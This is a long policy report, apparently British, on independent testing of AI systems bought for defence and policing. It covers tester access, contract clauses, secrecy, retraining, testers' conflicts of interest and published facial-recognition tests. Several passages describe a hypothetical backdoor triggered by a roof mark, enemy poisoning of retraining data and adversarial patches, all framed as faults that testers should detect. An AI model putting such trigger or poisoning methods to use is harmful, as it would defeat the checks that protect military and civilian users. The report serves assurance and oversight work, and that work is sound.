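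Governments could also rely on one another's tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, which completed its first guide to good practice in July. Common methods would help AISI use CAISI's results for models it cannot get itself. But AISI would have to trust a test it could not repeat, and American officials might withhold details of a serious flaw until they had fixed their own systems.

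## What the contract must settle: access, ownership and retesting

AISI has to persuade developers to let it test their models, but a ministry that buys a model can make the tester's access a condition of the sale. It has to do this before it signs the contract. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality* notes that procurement rules often limit changes to a contract after its award. A ministry that leaves access to the vehicle detector's training records out of the contract may be unable to add it later.

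### What a tester can conclude at each level of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. Black-box access gives a tester only the model's answers. White-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as its training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

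| What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude about the detector | A fault this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | How often it fails on the pictures tried | It misses vehicles in haze |
| The weights as well | Which inputs could make it fail, including some that nobody thought to try | A small mark on a van's roof hides the van |
| Training data and development records as well | Why it fails, and whether the test was fair | The supplier trained it on the test footage |

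A tester who sees just the model's answers would find the roof mark only by luck. A tester who has the weights can search for it by using the white-box method for designing adversarial patches, limited to a small area of the roof. If a sound model misses vans only when a pattern covers half the roof, but this one misses every van with a mark the size of a dinner plate, that is strong evidence of a planted backdoor, or at least of a dangerous weakness. The search can still miss other kinds of trigger, such as a faint tint across the whole picture.

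The tester would need the supplier's records to find out where the training pictures came from, because the weights would not show this. If the ministry tests the detector on footage from a commercial library, the records might show that the supplier had bought the same footage for training. A score of 94% would then partly reflect the detector's memory of that footage. The records could also help the tester trace the roof mark to one batch of pictures and the company that sold it.

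Some contracts might offer a grey-box arrangement, in which the tester sees some of the model's internal information, such as the score behind each of the detector's answers. If the detection threshold is 0.50 and light haze cuts a van's score from 0.95 to 0.51, a tester who sees only the answers records a correct detection, while one who also sees the scores knows that slightly thicker haze would probably make the detector miss the van.

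Records can't replace access to the model, because they may describe a different version from the one on the drone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Testers also need enough time to attack the model properly, even if they have its weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

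According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access to the internals of frontier models remains "highly limited". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that evaluators and developers have no shared definition of "sufficient" access. A contract that promises "appropriate access" could therefore lead to a dispute as soon as testing begins. Listing the files, the permitted tools and the number of working days would be safer.

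### How secrecy narrows the choice of tester and the test

A firm that wants to keep secret footage in its own office needs a Facility Security Clearance, the current name for List X approval (UK government, 2021). Under the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Facility Security Clearance Policy and Guidance* (2024), a contracting authority, such as a government department, has to sponsor the firm, which can't apply for itself. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they need a buyer to sponsor them and a buyer in a hurry will prefer a firm that already has clearance.

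The clearance also covers only one site, so a company with laboratories in London and Bristol may need two. Dstl screens all research workers unless they already hold a suitable clearance, so a university team could lose its best specialist in attacks on AI if that person is not approved. Suppose 12 firms have the skills to test the detector, five of them have cleared staff and two of those have a cleared site. If one of the two also works for the supplier, the ministry has only one independent bidder left. It could widen the choice by giving firms a room at a government site, but their staff would still need clearance.

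Retraining can change who is allowed to test a model. Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), a model developed with classified data is classified at least as highly as the data. A firm might examine the first version of the detector in an ordinary office, but not be allowed to hold the second version because the supplier retrained the detector on secret footage.

Secrecy about how a system will be used limits what a test can cover. Karner and colleagues found that assurance firms often have limited access to training data and to details of how defence bodies will use a system. For example, a tester who doesn't know that a drone system will be used over snow may spend the whole budget testing it on footage of green fields. The ministry could disclose the weather and flying height without naming the place, but even those details might reveal too much. Alternatively, the tester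 could write the test software using public footage and let cleared officials run it on footage from real missions, but the tester then couldn't examine the images behind any strange results.

Developers also have secrets to protect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that the more access an auditor has, the closer it comes to being able to rebuild the system. If a supplier refuses to share its weights, the tester cannot search for the roof mark. The supplier might agree to share them only with a tester that has never worked for its rivals, which further reduces the number of eligible testers. Charnock and colleagues consider the fear of leaks to rivals reasonable, since evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them.

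Casper and colleagues answer that a company's own employees may be a greater risk, because AI developers regularly recruit from one another. They also describe ways to protect the weights, such as letting testers run their tools on the supplier's computers without being able to copy the model, or having them work in a guarded room on the supplier's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. For the detector, a guarded room would probably be better than remote access if the tester brings the test footage on its own equipment and takes it away afterwards. Otherwise the supplier could keep the footage and train the next version on it.

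If a supplier still won't disclose something, the ministry could ask for a warranty, a contractual promise that a statement is true. Powell and Oswald suggest that warranties might sometimes make up for missing information, but doubt that they are enough for national security. If a false promise about training data led to a convoy driving into an ambush, damages would not undo the harm.

### Why patent and drawing clauses miss the model

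The ministry's standard contract conditions, called DEFCONs, deal with patents, designs and technical documents. Cooke argues in a 2026 brief for CSIS that they don't cover training data, model weights, evaluation data or configuration files, which hold the settings a model needs to run.

The difference matters when the ministry wants to change supplier. If it has the drawings for a bracket and the right to use them, another factory can make the bracket. But another company could not reproduce the detector from even a complete description of its design, because the detector's behaviour depends on weights produced by a particular set of pictures and training choices. A contract could give the ministry every document and still leave it unable to retrain the model, or even to repeat the original test.

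JSP 936 already tells teams to consider access to data and models throughout a system's life. Cooke wants standard clauses that give the ministry enforceable rights to that access.

**Rights to weights and data.** The contract would state what the ministry may do with the weights, the training data, the test data, the configuration files and the data the system collects in use. This prevents lock-in, where only the original supplier can maintain the detector. The ministry should also secure the right to withhold test footage from the supplier. So that an outside tester can use these rights, the contract could add Powell and Oswald's proposed clause allowing an independent third party to carry out audits and spot checks.

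**Disclosure of dependencies.** Suppliers would have to name the foundation models (large general-purpose models) and other outside components in their system, and the countries where it runs. They would do this when the contract is awarded and again after any material change. Without this clause, the ministry might buy a "British" detector and learn during a crisis that it sends every picture to a data centre abroad.

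Under an escrow clause, a neutral company would hold copies of the model's weights, training data and configuration files, and release them if the supplier failed or refused access. The clause protects the ministry only if the copy works and is up to date, so somebody should load it after each update and confirm that it gives the same answers as the version on the drones. Cooke also proposes naming a successor supplier in advance and requiring tools that help move the model to another provider.

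**Notice of changes.** A supplier would have to give a minimum period of notice before withdrawing a service or materially changing it. Otherwise, an unannounced update could replace the tested model with an untested one.

The contract would set aside money for monitoring, evaluation, retraining and updates for as long as the detector is in use. If the ministry left these costs for later negotiation, it might stop checking the output when its budget was cut, and nobody would notice if the model drifted.

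The parties would agree in advance which events require a decision on retraining, such as falling performance, operators' incident reports, a change in the environment or a new defence policy. One named person would make each decision, so that the supplier, the drone unit and the purchasing team couldn't each wait for the others to act.

Cooke would give routine retraining decisions to the Responsible AI Senior Officers. JSP 936 already requires these officers to ensure that every AI project they are responsible for has appropriate assurance. Deciding when to retrain each model would add to that work, and the officers already report a shortage of qualified staff. An engineer on the detector's project might decide faster, with the officer handling only disputed cases.

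### What the withdrawal of two Anthropic models showed about continuity

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the flaw was too narrow to justify a recall.

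The ban covered cyber defenders in allied countries (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions, but *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cited reports that Washington would not restore British access. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July (Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

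Suppose a British intelligence unit had been using Fable 5 to summarise reports. A clause requiring 90 days' notice wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic itself had no notice. Holding the weights in escrow might have failed too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence for transfers within a country as well as for exports. Under a similar order, an escrow company in London might need American permission to give the weights to a ministry in the same city. A frontier developer also seems unlikely to deposit its most valuable model for one customer, and the ministry would need a data centre to run it.

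Standard commercial terms would have made matters worse. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) warns that AI companies often treat a government order as an event beyond their control. This excuses them from providing the service, but the customer usually still has to pay. A large customer may be able to negotiate a lower fee during an interruption, or the right to end the contract without penalty.

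The disclosure clause would have helped most, because the unit would have known that it depended on an American model and could have prepared a substitute. The substitute needs its own tests, since good summaries from Fable 5 aren't evidence that another company's model will work well. If those tests took three weeks and the unit started them on 12 June, the 19-day interruption would have ended before the tests did. Units that can't manage without a model for that long should test a second one in advance and pay to keep the results current. Others could go back to reading the reports themselves.

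A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would at least involve the government that can cut off the service, although that government might break it if it feared for its security.

### Illustration: retraining the detector after six months

Running every test again after each update could leave the army with an outdated model for months. Cooke proposes a faster process for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data within the same operational domain. Material changes, which include a new model architecture, a new operational domain or a different level of risk, would still need full requalification. DAIC would publish the criteria, and each programme's technical and assurance authority would decide whether an update met them.

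Suppose the ministry accepts the detector in March, after it finds 564 of 600 vehicles in the test footage, or 94%. The contract requires a decision on retraining if the detection rate in service falls below 90%. By September the enemy has switched from lorries to civilian pickups, and a check on 50 vehicles gives a rate of 86%. That sample is too small to show that the rate is below 90%, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 93%. The same rate in a check on 500 vehicles would give an interval of about 83% to 89%, which is entirely below 90%. The retraining clause should therefore specify the sample size as well as the minimum rate.

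The named owner orders retraining, and the supplier adds 20,000 recent pictures from the same camera, heights and weather. It keeps the same architecture, and an analyst still checks every detection, so this is a routine update. If the ministry also wanted the drones to fly over snow, the change would be material. The brief doesn't list tests for each route, but combining its split with the rules in JSP 936 gives roughly this result:

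| Test | Routine update | Adding flights over snow |
|---|---|---|
| The original 600 vehicles | Repeat, with results for each vehicle type and condition | Repeat in the same way |
| New footage | Recent pickups that the supplier hasn't seen | Recent pickups, and all vehicle types over snow |
| Inputs from outside the domain | Repeat the original set | Design a new set, because snow is now inside the domain |
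| Patches and disguises | Build new attacks against the new weights | Do the same, and add winter camouflage |
| Drone processor and radio link | Short check in the laboratory | Full check, including the effects of cold |
| Analysts and flights | Analysts try the update on recorded missions | Repeat the flight trials with analysts |
| Ethical risk rating | Confirm that it still applies | Reassess it and seek any new approval |

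The original footage still matters because a model can lose old skills as it gains new ones. Suppose the retrained detector finds 24 vehicles that the old version missed, but misses 18 that the old version found. Its total rises from 564 to 570, or 95%. That gain could easily be luck, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 18 more than 40% of the time. But if 12 of the 18 newly missed vehicles are fuel tankers, and the footage contains only 20 tankers, the army has a serious problem that the overall score does not show.

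Testers should compare each update with both the previous version and the one the ministry originally accepted. If they compared it only with the previous version and allowed a drop of one percentage point each time, six updates could take the detector from 94% to 88% without any of them failing.

The routine route has a weakness in wartime, because some of the fresh data comes from places the enemy controls. An enemy who guessed that the supplier was collecting pictures of pickups could try to influence the training by painting marks on the trucks' roofs. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update to a frontier model, but for this detector, even a routine update should include checking the new pictures and searching the new weights. If the pictures are secret, only testers with the right clearance can do that work.

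The project also needs to keep its records up to date. Powell and Oswald recommend revising the system card after every retraining and saving a dated copy of the system when it causes harm. Investigators could then find out which version missed a particular lorry, even if the supplier had replaced that version the next day.

### What small firms stand to lose

A company with 12 employees might sell the same detector to ports, farms and the army. If its contract let the ministry give the detector's weights to a larger rival for retraining, the company could lose its most valuable asset in return for one order, so it might reasonably decline to bid. The ministry's ten largest suppliers already receive 39% of its procurement budget, according to the CSIS brief, and terms that only large companies can accept would probably raise that share.

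Cooke acknowledges the danger and recommends reviewing how the ministry treats intellectual property that a supplier owned before the contract. The proposed rights would also vary with each mission's needs, so the ministry wouldn't have to own everything. The company could keep the model and license the ministry to run, test and retrain it for defence purposes. The escrow agreement could limit release to a short list of events, such as insolvency or a refusal to provide support, and forbid the ministry's testers to use what they learn for another client.

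If escrow, disclosure and audits cost £40,000 a year, they would take up a fifth of a contract worth £200,000 a year but only 0.2% of one worth £20 million a year. Cooke would apply the disclosure and continuity clauses only above a threshold, but doesn't say what it should be. A threshold based on price alone would exempt a cheap detector that helps to direct artillery, so the ministry should also consider the ethical risk rating. If a small company supplies a high-risk system, the ministry could pay the extra costs.

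Testing firms have similar worries about the software they use to attack models. The ministry needs to be able to repeat the test after the next update, perhaps with a different firm, but it doesn't need to own the software to do that. It could own the footage and the marking rules, buy a licence to rerun the attacks, and let the firm keep the software to sell elsewhere.

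## Whether private testers are independent, competent and open to scrutiny

The ministry still has to decide whether to believe a testing firm's report, even if the contract gives the firm the vehicle detector's weights, the supplier's records and plenty of time. The firm might benefit from a particular result or lack the skill to find the detector's faults. If nobody outside the project can read the report, either problem could go unnoticed for years.

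### How a tester's interests can conflict

A tester has a conflict of interest if it stands to gain more from one result than another. Such a tester can still produce accurate reports, but readers have to rely more on its honesty.

A firm that tests the detector might also be developing its own, so a bad score would damage a rival. It might resell the supplier's models to ports and want a good score. It might have a contract to install the detector on the army's drones, and would lose that contract if the ministry rejected the detector. Even a firm that only does testing may hope for repeat work. If the officer who wants the detector in service by spring also chooses the next tester, the firm has a reason to avoid reporting poor results.

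A testing firm could bias a test without lying. It could film on clear days, or exclude a missed lorry from the results because of haze. It could defend each choice separately, but together they might turn a failure into a pass. The firm might also learn about a supplier's weaknesses during the test and use them when it later bids against that supplier.

### Faculty's work for government, OpenAI and Anthropic

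The best-known British case is Faculty, a London AI consultancy. *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* (Jolly, 2025), a *Guardian* article, reported that the company had worked closely with the government on AI safety while also developing AI for military drones. Rainbow Radio Online's repost of the full article, *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones*, describes joint work with the start-up Hadean on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring drone swarms. The *Guardian* understood that this work did not include weapons targeting. Faculty would not say whether it worked on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements.

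Faculty had tested models for AISI, and in November 2024 AISI also hired it to survey how people use language models for crime and other harmful purposes. The drone work doesn't clearly conflict with this, because AISI's verdict on a chatbot would have little effect on sales of a system that tracks vehicles. Natalie Bennett, a Green peer, objected more broadly, calling it a "serious concern" that one company was winning many government AI contracts while also testing language models for AISI. Faculty had good reason to please the government, since it had won at least £26.6 million of public contracts over several years and its sales in its latest financial year were £32 million.

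Faculty's relationship with OpenAI was a clearer conflict of interest. Faculty resold OpenAI's models and tested OpenAI's o1 before release, so a bad result could have hurt a business partner. It is unclear who commissioned the o1 test. Faculty did not list the companies whose models it had tested, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever assessed OpenAI's models for AISI.

The government had defended Faculty as "not conflicted through the development of their own model". This addresses the concern that a tester might mark down a rival's model, but not that it might favour a partner's. Faculty's spokesperson also said that the company helps to develop "novel AI models" for defence customers, so the government's argument holds only for the general-purpose models that AISI tests.

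Faculty replied that it had a decade of experience in AI safety, rigorous ethical policies and internal processes. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how the company kept its advice to AISI unbiased and avoided exploiting what it learned there in its other business. Faculty's van der Lem later told Sifted, a news site about start-ups, that many people had "treated it as an advert", which may be true but doesn't address Sanchez-Graells's concerns.

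The *Guardian* disclosed in its article that it had a conflict of interest, because the trust that owns the newspaper invests in a fund with a minority stake in Faculty. A testing firm could easily put a similar disclosure at the top of its report.

Faculty's interests have since become more complicated. The consultancy Accenture completed its purchase of the company on 16 March (Accenture, 2026), and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty would lead a partnership to put evaluators inside Anthropic. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, which they will use to test models and safeguards and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in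 such work over five years.

This arrangement could solve the problem of access, since an evaluator inside the company can watch a model develop instead of getting a few days with the finished product. But Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. There are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and a harsh report could make those customers hesitate to adopt it.

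Faculty's tie to OpenAI and its payment from Anthropic are documented conflicts of interest. There is no public evidence that either distorted a result. If Faculty still tests models for AISI, the institute should not use it to test Anthropic's.

### Scale AI and Advai

Scale AI tests language models for the Pentagon and also supplies it with AI software. Bloomberg describes Scale as backed by Meta, which develops its own language models.

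Suppose CDAO used Scale's benchmark to compare how well Donovan, Scale's document-search software, and a rival's product summarise after-action reports. If Scale knew that Donovan was good at quoting the relevant paragraph, it could give half the marks for quotations. That would sound reasonable, and a reviewer might never notice that it favoured Donovan. Scale could favour Meta's models in the same way, without changing any answers.

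Scale has both roles, but there is no public record of it scoring its own products or Meta's for a Pentagon purchase, so a conflict of interest in any particular test is possible but not established. CDAO could resolve the question by publishing a list of the models Scale has tested. Excluding Scale from testing may become harder as CDAO relies more on the company. Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public sector business, told Bloomberg that the department had been "pushing the limits" of the original $100 million deal.

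Advai helps design the tests in the AI Model Arena, but it also does data science work for the ministry and sells help with developing models. A conflict of interest would arise if Advai or one of its other clients entered a model in the Arena. No such case is public.

The Arena's automated scoring gives suppliers some protection because every model takes the same test, but it doesn't help if the choice of footage favours one model. Advai also has an interest in the platform's reputation, so somebody else should judge whether the Arena picks better models than the ministry's older methods. The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, the Arena's other partner, invests in security companies and might one day own part of an entrant. If it did, the government would need to declare that interest too.

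### How a buyer can limit conflicts

The ministry could bar a firm that tests the vehicle detector from supplying, installing or advising on the same system for, say, two years. This ban is easy to understand and check. But secrecy already leaves few eligible testers, and a ban on all other defence work might leave none. The wider ban might also lead the best firms to give up testing, since selling software to thousands of users can earn far more than examining one product. A narrower ban would cover only the system under test and its direct competitors. Advai could then keep its data science work but not build models for the Arena.

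If one contract covers both testing and installation, most of the firm's income may depend on the detector passing, which gives the firm another reason to report a pass. The ministry could instead pay a fixed fee for the test, whatever the result, and hire another company for the installation. An official outside the project should choose the tester, so that a firm doesn't lose its next job for reporting bad results.

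Government staff can also recheck part of the tester's work. Suppose a contract requires a detector to find 90% of vehicles, and it finds 534 of 600, or 89%. The tester records 30 of the misses as successes and reports 564, or 94%. If officials recheck a random tenth of the results, or 60 vehicles, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30 false records.

The recheck wouldn't catch a firm that filmed only in good weather, because all its marks would be correct. To prevent that, the ministry would have to choose the footage itself, or at least specify how much of it shows haze, dusk and distant vehicles. It would need its own experts to do this well.

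### How a buyer can recognise a good tester

An independent firm can still do poor work, and a buyer in Britain has no dependable certificate to look for. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government acknowledged that the quality of assurance services was unclear. Some organisations certify people who work in AI assurance, but UKAS has accredited none of those organisations. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

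The government considered three ways to improve quality:

- **Professionalisation:** certify or register individuals who have the right skills.
- **Process certification:** certify a method, such as a firm's procedure for finding bias.
- **Accreditation:** have UKAS check that a firm is competent and impartial.

It chose to start with individuals. Certifying a method now could freeze it before experts agree that it is good. Certification could also be slow and expensive. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for secure technology, it takes six months to a year on average, and many companies avoid it because of the cost. Accrediting firms would require standards for AI assurance, which are still few and narrow, although UKAS is running a pilot for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI.

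These are good reasons for caution, but a certificate for individuals would answer only part of the ministry's question. A certified engineer could still miss the roof mark if the firm gave them two days and no access to the weights. The ministry also wouldn't learn from the certificate that the engineer's employer sells the supplier's models.

The UK government launched a consortium in the first half of 2026 to help make AI testing a profession. The computing institute BCS leads it, and the other founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. At its launch, the consortium planned to spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and mapping the information that testers need from their clients. A professional certificate would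 come later.

No defence, intelligence or police body is among the founding members, so the skills framework may not cover work such as attacking a drone's vision system. Some members also have a commercial interest in the outcome. BSI sells algorithm audits, and the National Physical Laboratory charges for testing. Their experience is valuable, but they could favour rules that suit their own services. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the consortium's two independent experts can provide some balance.

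In the roadmap, the government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new testing methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) described the National Physical Laboratory's new £10.5 million centre as a "central pillar" of the fund. If the centre's money comes out of the original £11 million, at most about £500,000 remains for everyone else. The government may have added money, but the public figures don't show whether it did.

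The centre has had eight months to work on better ways of measuring AI. It should eventually help a buyer judge whether a firm's method is sound. So far, none of the three measures lets an army officer look up which firms are good at testing vehicle detectors.

The ministry could examine testers without waiting for a testing profession to form. Its engineers could plant a different fault in each of ten copies of a detector and give every bidder a week to find them. If one firm found nine faults and another found five, this would be useful evidence that the first was better, but not proof, because two firms that each find 70% of such faults on average would differ by four or more about one time in 12 by chance. The engineers would also have to plant new faults for each competition, because firms would remember the old ones.

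### Whether outsourcing drains public skill

Engineers learn a lot from running a test, such as why a detector fails at dusk or how a supplier's report can mislead. If a contractor does all the work, its staff take much of that knowledge with them. After several contracts, the ministry might be unable to write the next specification without help from a firm that hopes to win the contract.

But the ministry can't do all the testing itself while it has too few specialists. If it tried, many tests would be delayed, and some systems would enter service with only the supplier's assurance of their quality. An outside test is better than no test, even if the ministry's staff learn little from it.

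The shortage affects private firms as well. According to the roadmap, assurance companies struggle to attract and keep skilled people, and they train auditors themselves because there is no clear route into the job. If the ministry employs six people who can test a detector and a contractor hires three of them to do work for the ministry, the country has no more testers than before, and the ministry has lost half the people who could check the contractor's report.

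Facial-recognition testing shows one way to keep some testing skill in the public sector. In 2022 the Metropolitan Police collected images and video for testing, and the National Physical Laboratory, a public body under DSIT, has now used them to test products from three companies. The laboratory's scientists gain experience with every test, and the police don't have to collect new pictures each time. But the material is getting old, and all the filming took place on bright, sunny days.

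For the vehicle detector, the ministry could hire outsiders for occasional specialised jobs, such as taking a drone's processor apart. It should keep enough of its own staff to write the claim, choose the footage and recheck the results. The contract could also require the firm to work alongside two officials and ensure that they can repeat the test afterwards. JSP 936 already sets a general expectation that outside help will build the skills of the ministry's staff, and these terms would let the ministry enforce it.

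### What published police tests reveal

The police tests also show how much outsiders can learn when a government publishes the results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examines the software that British police forces use to search the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software looks for similar faces among custody photos.

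The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and about 180,000 custody photos. It ran 3,513 searches for people who had another photo in the test database and 3,914 for people who did not. With no minimum score for a match, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a minimum of 0.9, it found the right person in 91.9% of those searches and made no false matches.

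Lowering the minimum to 0.8 produced large differences between groups:

| Person searched for | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

A false match mainly threatens the person whose custody photo the software returns, because that person could become a suspect. Trained officers review the results, but the laboratory did not test how many errors they catch.

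Because the method is public, readers can also see how the test differs from police work. The police database has more than 19 million photos, over 100 times as many as the test database. When false matches are rare, their rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of photos. A rate of 0.04% could therefore become about 4% at the same setting if the two databases had a similar mix of people.

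The Home Office published these results on 4 December 2025. Its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* dates the decision to commission testing to winter 2023. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the results were published. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the minimum score, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later when forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

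The forces had a real operational concern. Under the stricter setting, about 420 of every 1,000 searches would no longer produce a possible match, and some of those lost matches were probably correct. Without knowing how many were correct, nobody can say whether the council gave up a useful safeguard or avoided a serious loss of leads. The test was independent of the software's supplier, but the buyer could still set the findings aside in private.

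Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did not know either. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Publication soon led to questions in Parliament. A minister replied, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), that the government had already acted on the findings. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm which, it says, showed no statistically significant bias in an independent test.

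The police have also published tests of live facial recognition. An Essex Data Ethics Committee (2025) recorded that a Cambridge University study had found bias in how often Essex Police's system recognised people on its watchlist. The Home Office recommended another study by the National Physical Laboratory. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the force stopped using the system after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) says the force commissioned both studies because of its duty to treat all citizens fairly.

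The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. At a setting that police have used, with 18,000 people on the watchlist, the system recognised 89% of the listed volunteers who walked past. It raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 people who were not on the list. Differences between groups were not statistically significant at this setting. At a lower setting, false alerts differed enough between groups that the laboratory judged the system inequitable.

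Both studies could be right, since they may have used different people and conditions. The laboratory's recognition rates ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, but only 86 white men and 51 Black men took part, so the test could have missed a real gap of several percentage points. If both reports had been secret, the force could have quoted the one it preferred. Publication also lets other researchers investigate why the results differ.

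These tests aren't fully open. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell journalists which setting forces currently use for database searches. Karner and colleagues found that the laboratory subcontracted some of its facial-recognition testing, so readers also need to know who did each part of the work and what else that company sells. Tussell's *Equitability testing for LFR* (2025) does give the price of one test in South Wales, a £140,000 award to the laboratory.

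The Home Office has been more guarded about testing the systems that check people's identities remotely. Stotles' *Biometric Testing and Assurance (BT&A) Services* lists a planned £2 million purchase of independent testing, but suppliers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the details. Fraudsters could use some of those details, which is a reason to restrict access.

Defence ministries are even more secretive. Outsiders can't read the Arena's scores, the results of the Royal Navy trial that preceded it or the benchmarks that Scale built for CDAO, so they have to trust that somebody inside government noticed and acted on any flaws.

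### The American framework that nobody outside can read

The US government has refused to publish even the rules for its voluntary tests of frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had finished the framework for these tests in August 2026 but not released it. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework that month under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on the group's behalf that the government is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

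The lawsuit led the government to hand over 132 pages in September, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, which describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The two sides then reached an agreement about the key documents, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce them.

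Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the refusal that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent on 30 October. The office found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in total, and withheld all of them. One is the seven-page framework, another is a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and the other 28 are messages to AI companies that identify "trusted partners" with permission to use a model before its release.

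The office cited national security, confidential business information and legal advice, among other grounds. It said that the list of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. Hiding some of this is arguably reasonable, since a spy who wanted an unreleased model could use the list to choose which partners to target. The need to keep all seven pages of the framework secret is less clear. The office could probably reveal how long a review takes and who makes the decision without helping an attacker. However, it maintains that it can't separate any part for release, and no court ruling on this was public in early November.

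The refusal to name the partners also hides possible conflicts of interest. A trusted partner might compete with the company whose model it sees, or test a model it hopes to sell later. The public can't check for either problem without knowing who the partners are. Congress could ask for the list in confidence, but someone there would have to decide to do so.

### What has to stay secret

A government doesn't have to choose between publishing a whole report and hiding it. For the vehicle detector, the ministry could divide the information like this:

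| Information | Could the ministry publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planned missions, unfixed faults and disguises that work | No | An enemy could use them |
| Test footage | No, unless the ministry has stopped using it | Suppliers could train their models on it |
| Number of trials, scoring rules and the tester's access | Usually | Readers can judge the test without learning where the detector fails |
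| Detection rate | Sometimes, or after a delay | An overall rate reveals less than separate rates for haze or snow |
| The tester's other clients and products | Usually | Readers can see possible conflicts |
| Total spending on AI testing | Yes | An annual total doesn't reveal any particular mission |

There are fair objections to publishing even the safer items. Suppliers who know the scoring rules may tune their models to them. Hackers could target a testing firm that is publicly known to hold secret footage. For the most sensitive projects, the ministry could publish a statement that it had checked for conflicts of interest, and give the firm's name and the details to an outside overseer.

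Overseers don't need to publish everything they read. In its 2026 report on the cuts to the Pentagon's test office, GAO told Congress about a serious risk without exposing a fault in any weapon. Britain's National Audit Office, which examines how departments spend money, could review a sample of secret tests. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already reads secret evidence about the intelligence agencies, but most defence testing falls outside its work.

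Elected politicians can also get useful answers from testers. In May 2023 a scientist from the National Physical Laboratory told MPs the laboratory had found that the Metropolitan Police's system showed bias at low settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. He said he believed the police did not use those settings, which MPs could then check. In the same year a House of Lords committee looked at autonomous weapons and called for an international agreement on how the laws of war apply to lethal drones. Such an agreement could improve the rules for using these weapons, but it wouldn't show whether a particular detector had passed its tests.

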